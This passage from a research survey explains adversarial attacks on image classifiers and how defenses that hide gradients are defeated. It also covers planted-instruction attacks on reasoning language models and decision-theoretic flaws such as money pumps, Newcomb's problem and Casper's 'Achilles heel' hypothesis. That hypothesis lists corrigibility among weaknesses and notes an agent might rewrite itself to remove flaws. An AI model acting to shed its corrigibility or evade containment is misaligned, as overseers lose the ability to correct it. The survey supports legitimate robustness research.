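A defense can hide the gradient in three ways, and Athalye and colleagues found a way around each. The first is to add a step with no useful gradient to the network. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero. The attacker can run the image through the rounding, then calculate the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing. The attack on printed pictures treated the printer the same way.

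The second way is to add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws. The third way is to run many rounds of calculation before classifying, which can make the gradient vanish or explode as it passes back through them. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through those rounds.

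These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defenses, reducing five to an accuracy of 5% or less and the sixth to 9%. They partially defeated the seventh, which was tested on handwritten digits and kept 55%. The other two defenses didn't hide gradients. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it kept 47%, and a variant of it kept 15% on CIFAR-10 against smaller perturbations.

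Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of hidden gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the weights work better than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

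Each sign means that a supposedly weaker method does better than it should, or that a stronger attack gains nothing from its advantage. But a defense can show none of these signs and still hide its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as proof of robustness, especially for defenses that inject random noise.

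### AutoAttack

Part of the problem was that each team tested its own defense with settings it chose itself. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed test called AutoAttack, which leaves nothing to adjust. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that halves its step size when progress stalls and returns to the best point found so far.
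- A second version of Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the image and uses only the model's scores, so hidden gradients don't stop it.

The second loss deals with overconfident networks, whose gradients round to zero as they did under defensive distillation. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 can have this effect without changing any label. Croce and Hein divide by a difference between scores, so that the multiplication cancels out:

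loss = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the raw score of the correct label. With scores of 8 for "pig", 3 for "airliner" and 2 for "cat", the loss for a picture of a pig is −5/6. It is still −5/6 after multiplying by 1,000, and it becomes positive once a wrong label wins.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

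AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, because no attack can establish a network's true robust accuracy. If a network misclassifies 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images, those failures are certain. The attacks used failed on the other 7,371, but a better attack might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify.

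### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack. The table shows the best CIFAR-10 result at a budget of 8/255 for each year in which a model set a new record. The results come from a copy of the leaderboard dated April 2026. If a stronger attack than AutoAttack has lowered a model's result, the table uses the lower figure.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
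|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinary network on the same list scores 0.0% under attack. Much of the recent progress came from training on pictures made by image generators. The model that set the 2023 record used 50 million of them, and the one that set the 2024 record used 300 million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

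If models were ranked by AutoAttack alone, a different one would lead. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported 75.28% after adding a filter to the network that holds the 73.71% record. The filter uses each internal channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. It replaces any value within ασ of μ with μ and leaves the rest unchanged. They chose α to give the best robustness without hurting ordinary accuracy. They reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label but can be exploited by an attacker.

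The filter's slope is also zero around the average. Amini and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to training with the filter, which is why they added it afterwards, but it also hinders AutoAttack's gradient attacks. When the attacker calculates a substitute gradient through the filter, the model's robust accuracy on RobustBench is 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the filter. A second network had 71.07% without the filter and 72.08% with it, but the better attack reduced the latter figure to 68.94%, so there is no sign of a real gain in either case.

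Other entries lost more accuracy. One defense fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers created adversarial examples against the network it was built on and then used them against the defense itself. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after more restarts of Square Attack.

No newer model had joined the leaderboard by July 2026, but *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reported 76.63% in September for a randomized network that never trained on attacked images. The test averaged gradients over 20 random draws, which is the right way to handle randomness. But the version of AutoAttack for random models leaves out Square Attack, so every attack in it needs a useful gradient. If something other than randomness hides the gradient, this test could miss it, as standard AutoAttack did with MeanSparse. Attacks transferred from ordinary networks would be a good check.

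### Real robustness or hidden gradients?

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, ran checks of this kind on their own defense, which trains image classifiers by reinforcement learning. During training, the network samples a label from its own probabilities half the time and picks one completely at random the other half. It receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct. The table shows the accuracy of small networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The last column uses images altered to fool the ordinary network in the first row.

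| Training | Projected gradient descent | Auto-PGD | Square Attack | Transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.00% | 15.42% | 11.60% | 5.81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.77% | 16.71% | 11.96% | 8.29% |
| Ordinary, with attacked images | 4.96% | 24.87% | 19.55% | 9.53% |
| Reinforcement learning, with attacked images | 48.63% | 36.27% | 32.41% | 30.88% |

(The ordinary network did worse under projected gradient descent than under the stronger Auto-PGD, so the tests probably used different budgets. Only comparisons within a column are safe, except between the first and last columns, which both use projected gradient descent.)

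Reinforcement learning alone mostly hid the gradient from attacks. Its advantage of 51 points in the first column shrinks to about one point under Auto-PGD and less than half a point under Square Attack. Attacking another network and transferring the images also worked far better than attacking the network directly, which is one of the warning signs. Zou and colleagues traced the effect to successive gradients during an attack, which pointed in similar directions on the ordinary network but in unrelated or opposite directions on the one trained by reinforcement learning. They conclude that the adversarial examples are still there and are only harder to find.

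In the last row, combining both methods also helped against Square Attack and transferred images, neither of which uses the defended network's gradient. Some of that gain is probably real. But the transferred images still did more damage than the direct attack, so this network's gradient is masked too, and a better attack might lower all four figures. Reinforcement learning also used 2,000 passes through the training images instead of 100, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody has shown that the gain holds for networks as large as those at the top of the leaderboard.

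### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would finish the job. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the data grow, leaving a loss of E. B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images, and better images lower the loss.

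According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its amount of data. A network less than a third of that size, trained with the same computing power, did one percentage point better. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. Running that many calculations on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 would take roughly 3,000 years.

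The prediction therefore extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. It also applies only to one type of network trained in one way. The more reliable conclusion is that scaling up current methods takes an enormous amount of compute to gain a few more points, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and network designs.

To interpret the predicted ceiling, three members of the team labeled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. If people also labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling.

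That agreement may be partly a coincidence. The perturbations were built to fool one network, and attacking a more robust network would produce different ones. The result also doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

The study shows that flaws in the benchmark explain some of the network's failures. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labeled object, and many of them showed a different object instead. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.

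### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered images but don't compare it with an ordinary network's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for all 186 robust models on the leaderboard. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Images and budget | All robust models, compared with the best ordinary model | All robust models, compared with an ordinary model of similar design | Ten most robust, compared with the best ordinary model |
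|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

Comparing models of similar design is the fairest way to measure how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs that would be more accurate anyway. The comparison is still approximate, since for about half the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the accuracy gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

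The earlier example with two measurements shows why making a classifier robust should lower its accuracy on ordinary data. The second measurement is fragile but informative, and a robust classifier has to give it up. A classifier that uses both measurements, with weights of 1 and 40, is right 98.7% of the time on ordinary data but only 7.6% of the time when an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time on ordinary data and 78.8% of the time under the same attack.

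Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends partly on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images but fails on every attacked one, while the record robust network has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust network makes fewer only when more than about 7% of images are attacked. Attacks are much rarer than that in many applications, though a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. A developer can also combine the two kinds of network, and one such mixture on the leaderboard reaches 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack.

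### Proofs instead of tests

A certified defense proves mathematically that no attack within some distance of an image can succeed, instead of searching for attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than certified accuracy, so the model's true robust accuracy lies between the two.

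One method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes the resulting range for every unit in the network. If one value may lie anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53 and another from 0.37 to 0.43, a unit that doubles the first and subtracts the second must give a result between 0.51 and 0.69. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. The ranges get wider with every layer, so the method needs special training and works best on small networks. One such network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

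Randomized smoothing works with almost any network. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the share of copies with each label can't change much.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the distance within which the most common label is guaranteed to stay the same:

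r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the share of copies with the most common label, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the share with the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Because the shares are estimated from random samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

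With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58 in L2 distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, that covers a change of up to 2.7/255 in every pixel value. The usual budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 change of about 1.74. A radius that large with the same noise would require the network to give the same label to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies, which nobody could confirm by sampling. More noise increases the radius for the same p₁ and p₂, but makes the image harder to classify.

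A certificate guarantees that the label won't change for nearby inputs, but not that the label is correct. A classifier that labels every image a cat would be certified on all of them. If an attacker has already altered an image and the classifier confidently mislabels it, the wrong label can also be certified. This doesn't matter on a benchmark, where the correct labels are known and wrong answers don't count, but in use there is no correct label to check against.

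Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates knows the smallest change that could alter the label and can skip anything smaller. Certificates for norm-bounded changes also usually don't cover rotating or shifting an image. A correct certificate can still protect the wrong label if a small change alters what the image shows, as it did with Tramèr and colleagues' handmade digits.

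### More time to reason

Language models allow a different defense, which uses extra computing power on each answer instead of on training. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They attacked the models in several ways, including with instructions planted in web pages, and varied how long the models reasoned. In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer, even though the models had not been specifically trained against those attacks.

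Longer reasoning helped less with harmful requests whose wording left it unclear whether the model's rules allowed an answer. Thinking longer about an ambiguous rule does not necessarily make it clearer. Zaremba and colleagues also described some attacks that made the model think less and others that drew it into long, unproductive reasoning. CatAttack's suggested answer had a similar effect on DeepSeek R1.

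*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) replied that the benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. Longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust when the attacker could affect only the final answer, but it made them less robust when the reasoning was exposed, because a secret or a harmful instruction had more places to appear. If each part of the reasoning has an independent 1% chance of containing it, the chance that it appears at least once is about 10% with ten parts and 63% with a hundred.

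These results are compatible because they measure different kinds of failure. Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a planted instruction before it answers, but it also produces more text that can go wrong. Hiding that text may not be enough for an agent that calls tools while it reasons, since a harmful action can take effect before the model reaches its final answer. As with image classifiers, an attack success rate near zero covers only the attacks that someone tried.

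## What is a decision-theoretic weakness?

A decision-theoretic weakness is a flaw in an agent's rule for choosing or betting that makes it lose even when it reads its situation correctly. Adversarial training, certificates and longer reasoning would not remove such a flaw even if they worked perfectly, because they aim to stop an altered input from changing a model's answer. Calling a choice bad requires a standard for choosing well, usually expected utility.

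### Expected utility

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, begins with a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Weighting each result by its probability gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3, so the bet gains £3 on average. Expected utility theory extends this calculation to choices that aren't about money. It replaces the pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and the coin's chances with credences, which are the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act a is

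EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(a, s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s is the true state. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

An agent can follow the rule without doing the calculation. A mathematical result known as a representation theorem shows that an agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility whenever its preferences satisfy four axioms:

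- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between them.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative in both gambles is the same.

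### Paying to end where you began

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a professor who violates transitivity by preferring job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor holds A, and the dean offers to exchange it for C in return for $20. Since the professor prefers C, the exchange looks worth the money. The dean then exchanges C for B and B for A, charging $20 each time. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off by its own standards. The professor knows the terms of every contract and the price of every exchange, so better information would not help.

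A professor who foresaw the whole series of exchanges might refuse the first one. Philosophers answered this objection some twenty years ago with a money pump that works on agents who plan ahead by backward induction, working out their last choice first and reasoning back from there. But that pump relied on the strange assumption that the agent would go on trusting its future rationality even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the assumption by designing a series in which, at every choice, the rational move under backward induction ends the series. Foresight alone therefore doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences.

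### Bets that lose whatever happens

A person's beliefs can be exploitable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 that a statement is true and the same credence that it is false. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer spends $1.02 to receive $1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like these, which the buyer finds acceptable individually but which together guarantee a loss.

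*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits the original argument to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti's theorem concerns an agent that will buy or sell a $1 ticket on any statement at a price equal to its credence. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against this agent if and only if its credences break the laws of probability. Those laws require that no credence is negative, that a statement certain to be true has a credence of 1, and that if A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

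Suppose an agent breaks the last law, with credences of 0.30 in A, 0.40 in B and 0.60 in "A or B". A bookmaker sells the agent tickets on A and on B for a total of 70 cents, and buys a ticket on "A or B" from the agent for 60 cents. If A or B is true, the agent collects $1 and pays out $1. If neither is true, nobody pays anything. The agent loses 10 cents either way.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that the proof in the other direction takes the average over all outcomes. If the prices fit a probability function, every ticket has an average gain of zero according to that function, and so does any combination of tickets. A combination that lost in every case would have an average below zero, so no such combination exists. This property, called coherence, is a weak requirement. An agent that gives rain a 1% chance in a monsoon can still be coherent. It will lose money on most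 days, but nobody can guarantee the loss in advance.

### Newcomb's problem

The formula for expected utility does not specify whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the state of the world. The right choice in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, depends on the answer. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A very reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in B if it expected the agent to take only B, and has left B empty otherwise.

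| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In evidential decision theory, the agent uses the probability of each state given its choice, P(s | a). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. By this calculation, the agent should take only B whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

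An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its choice can bring about. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, so for both options the agent uses the same probability p that B is full. Taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

Philosophers still dispute which choice in Newcomb's problem is the mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, holds that taking both boxes is rational, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and most people who take both leave with $1,000. On his view, two-boxers win less because the predictor gave them worse options, and they still choose the best option available to them. Evidential decision theorists think the smaller winnings show that taking both boxes is a mistake.

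Evidential decision theory has its own problem case, the smoking lesion. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An agent that enjoys smoking has no reason to abstain, since abstaining can't remove the lesion. A simple evidential agent abstains anyway, because not smoking would be evidence that it doesn't have the lesion.

Casper settles such cases by asking which rule an agent would want to commit to beforehand, and by that test two-boxing is the failure. The test won't persuade a causal theorist. Committing to one box before the predictor looks causes the million to be there, so a causal theorist would gladly do it, or even pay to do it. But no choice can have that effect once the predictor has looked, so causal theorists see no contradiction in wanting to commit to one box beforehand and judging it right to take both afterward.

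### An offer that looks good and loses money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case that is harder to excuse, in which the causal agent could decline to play and lose nothing, but pays to play. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both of them know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

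Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that she predicted the left box, a 40% chance that she predicted the right box and a 10% chance that she predicted no purchase. Each box holds $3 unless she predicted that the buyer would take it, so the left box has a 50% chance of being full and the right box has a 60% chance. Their expected values are therefore $1.50 and $1.80. Each box costs $1, so a causal buyer takes the right one, expecting a gain of 80 cents.

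Other beliefs don't help. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted the left and the right box, and p₀ that she predicted no purchase. The left box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the right box with probability p₀ + p₁. Together these add up to

2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1, so at least one of the two probabilities is one half or more. Some box therefore always looks worth at least $1.50, and buying it seems to gain at least 50 cents.

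The seller expects the buyer to lose 25 cents on average. She has a 75% chance of having predicted whichever box the buyer takes, so that box has only a 25% chance of holding money. It is worth 75 cents on average, and the buyer pays a dollar for it. An evidential buyer does this calculation before choosing and buys nothing. The causal buyer reaches the same figure only after paying, when the purchase itself is evidence that the box is empty.

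The agent loses only on average, and how to calculate that average is what's in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added a step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A causal agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and it forecasts the result of that purchase as it would any other event, expecting to lose 25 cents on average. Paying 20 cents is better, so it pays, although it could have kept the money by refusing both offers. The seller doesn't need inside information, which would let a bookmaker beat anyone. A third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without her ever looking inside.

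The earlier example of a combination of choices that always loses fifty cents doesn't need a predictor. It is a variant of the smoking lesion that Casper takes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which smoking gains $1 for someone without the lesion and costs $1 for someone with it. Suppose 80% of smokers have the lesion and 80% of non-smokers don't. A causal agent that puts its own chance of having the lesion at 40% expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 20 cents by smoking, so it smokes. Someone then offers it a bet that wins 50 cents if it has the lesion and loses $1.50 if it doesn't. Because it has smoked, the agent now puts its chance of having the lesion at 80%, so it expects to gain 0.8 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 1.50 = 10 cents from the bet and accepts. It loses 50 cents in total whether it has the lesion (−1 + 0.50) or not (1 − 1.50).

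### How causal theorists reply

The seller in the box offer needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put between $2.00 and $2.22 in the boxes instead of $3 and still profit from a purchase that looks good to the buyer. People can be predicted that well. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A computer program that makes no random choices is even easier to predict, because anyone with its code can run a copy.

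A buyer who tosses a coin would beat the seller. But standard causal decision theory never requires the toss, because the agent doesn't strictly prefer it to taking the box that looks best. The seller can also discourage the toss by emptying both boxes if she sees a coin.

A defender might instead call the case irrelevant because nobody designed the theory for buyers whose choices a seller can predict. That objection is hard to defend, since the theory's best-known problem, Newcomb's problem, also involves a predictor. It is even harder to defend for anyone who wants to apply the theory to software, whose choices can be easier to predict.

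Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer use the probabilities it had before it started deliberating. He prefers a slightly different version of the theory, in which an option must still look best at the moment of choosing. Neither box passes this test, because when the agent is about to buy one, the other looks better. Buying nothing fails too, because it is evidence that both boxes are full. The agent should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, each box has an even chance of holding $3 and the agent makes a profit on average, which the evidential buyer does not. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz thinks the norms of rationality may give no guidance.

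Oesterheld and Conitzer object to a similar proposal, arguing that a theory should also give advice to predictable agents. They find it more promising to let the buyer hold several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under one of the distributions, so this buyer declines. The buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 under every distribution.

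The offer is therefore strong evidence against one common version of causal decision theory, but weaker evidence against causal decision theory in general. The distinction matters less to an engineer, because a machine will have whichever version its training happens to produce.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the decision rule loses money only when combined with a particular belief. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer one half, because she already knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of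 her wakings would follow heads.

Casper offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another at each waking. The amounts are in dollars.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −13 | +16 |
| Monday's bet | +11 | −9 |
| Tuesday's bet | None | −9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

On Sunday everyone agrees that heads has a probability of one half, so the first bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 13 = $1.50 and Beauty takes it. If she is a halfer and uses causal decision theory, she counts only the current bet, so each later bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1. She takes those too and loses $2 however the coin lands.

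Beauty can avoid the loss by changing either her belief or her decision rule. A halfer who uses evidential decision theory assumes that she makes the same choice at both wakings, so tails would cost her $18 and the bet is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 18 = −$3.50. For a thirder who uses causal decision theory, it is worth 11/3 − 18/3, or about −$2.33. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proved that both combinations are immune to Dutch books as long as Beauty has the same information at every waking. The evidential halfer doubles the stakes on tails, which has the same effect on her choices as doubling the weight of tails, as the causal thirder does.

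*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) showed that the immunity disappears when the wakings look different. Beauty now always wakes twice. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either gray or the opposite color to Monday's. On Sunday, she can take a bet that wins $22 if Tuesday's room is gray and loses $20 otherwise. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can take another bet that loses $24 if Tuesday's room is gray and wins $9 otherwise.

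In a white room, three equally likely cases remain, and in two of them the coin landed "opposite". A causal agent values the second bet at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −$2 and refuses. An evidential agent reasons that if she accepts here, she also accepts in the black room, so she wins $18 on "opposite". She values the bet at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = $4 and accepts. Across both bets, she then loses $2 in every case (22 − 24 on "gray", and −20 + 9 + 9 on "opposite"). Her mistake is to count the black-room bet only where it wins, because being in a white room rules out the one case where it would lose.

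The argument assumes that her choice in a white room is strong evidence of what she would do in a black one, which seems reasonable given the symmetry. So there is a Dutch book against each theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) blames causal decision theory for the first one and keeps the halfer's belief. A thirder can just as well blame the belief, because the bets prove only that the belief and the decision theory can't both be right.

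### The Achilles heel hypothesis

Casper's proposal is that advanced AI systems might have weaknesses of this kind without anyone noticing. An Achilles heel, in this sense, has to meet four conditions:

- Implantability: design or training can introduce it.
- Stability: it stays in the system over time.
- Impairment: it causes failures in unusual situations.
- Subtlety: it does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

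Casper hypothesizes that a highly successful agent, even a superintelligent one, can have decision-theoretic weaknesses. Three of his nine candidates are decision theories: evidential, causal, and "updateful", which means choosing what looks best now over what the agent would earlier have committed to. The other six are corrigibility (accepting shutdown or correction), the belief that one is living in a simulation, the assumptions behind bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem, models of the future in which expected rewards grow without limit, an aversion to assigning probabilities without data, and "Löbian" pitfalls, in which an agent goes wrong by reasoning about proofs of its own actions. Casper suggests that developers could use some of these weaknesses to contain a dangerous system.

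An aversion to assigning probabilities is a weakness that can look harmless, because it rarely matters in ordinary statistics. Suppose someone hands an agent one of two sealed envelopes and says truthfully that each holds at least $8 and that one holds twice as much as the other. If the agent's envelope holds X, the other holds 2X or X/2. With no starting beliefs about the amounts, the agent may treat these as equally likely whatever X is. It would value the other envelope at 0.5 × 2X + 0.5 × X/2 = 1.25X, an expected gain of at least $2, so it would pay $1 to switch. By the same reasoning, it would then pay another $1 to switch back. An agent with any reasonable starting beliefs avoids this, because a very large X makes it more likely that the other envelope holds less. Casper suggests that a system might learn this aversion from one-sided textbooks.

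Stability looks like the hardest of the four conditions to meet. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's predictor tomorrow would rewrite its own code today to take one box. It could also build a successor without the flaw. Casper concedes that most of the candidate weaknesses are not stable by default in a system that creates other systems, and that a system could overcome some of them just by reading about them.

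### How training could produce such a rule

A system can act on a decision theory that no one programmed into it. For example, a developer could reward a system for guessing the coin flip correctly in many Sleeping Beauty experiments. If the coin lands tails in 50 of 100 experiments, a system that always guesses "tails" is right in 50 experiments but at 100 of the 150 wakings. According to Casper, rewarding the system once per experiment would teach it the halfer's odds, and rewarding it at every waking would teach it the thirder's.

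Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a more rigorous account of how a standard learning method can lead an agent to two-box. They studied agents that learn a value for each action, meaning its expected reward, and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. They extended the ordinary Markov decision process so that rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action.

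In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box, the average rewards are

one box: 10p
two boxes: 10p + 5

Taking two boxes always pays 5 more than taking one. But if the agent takes one box with probability p, its overall average is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box. An agent that takes one box 90% of the time earns 9.5 on average. It observes that one box has paid about 9 and two boxes about 14, so it shifts toward two boxes. Both values fall as it shifts, but the gap stays at 5, so it ends up always taking two boxes and earning 5, half of what it could have earned. This can happen even if its estimates of the two values are accurate at every stage.

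Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. In this problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent that stops exploring too early can keep taking one box because it never learns what taking both would pay. Some agents never settle on a policy. In a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied the agent's probabilities, with a loss counting ten times as much as a win, the agents kept shifting between moves.

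Self-driving cars provide a realistic example of the dependence on policy. Suppose a developer tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, and careful driving does better. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so the test doesn't measure how they would treat cars they knew to be careful. Once thousands of careful cars are on the road, people learn that the cars always give way and begin cutting them off.

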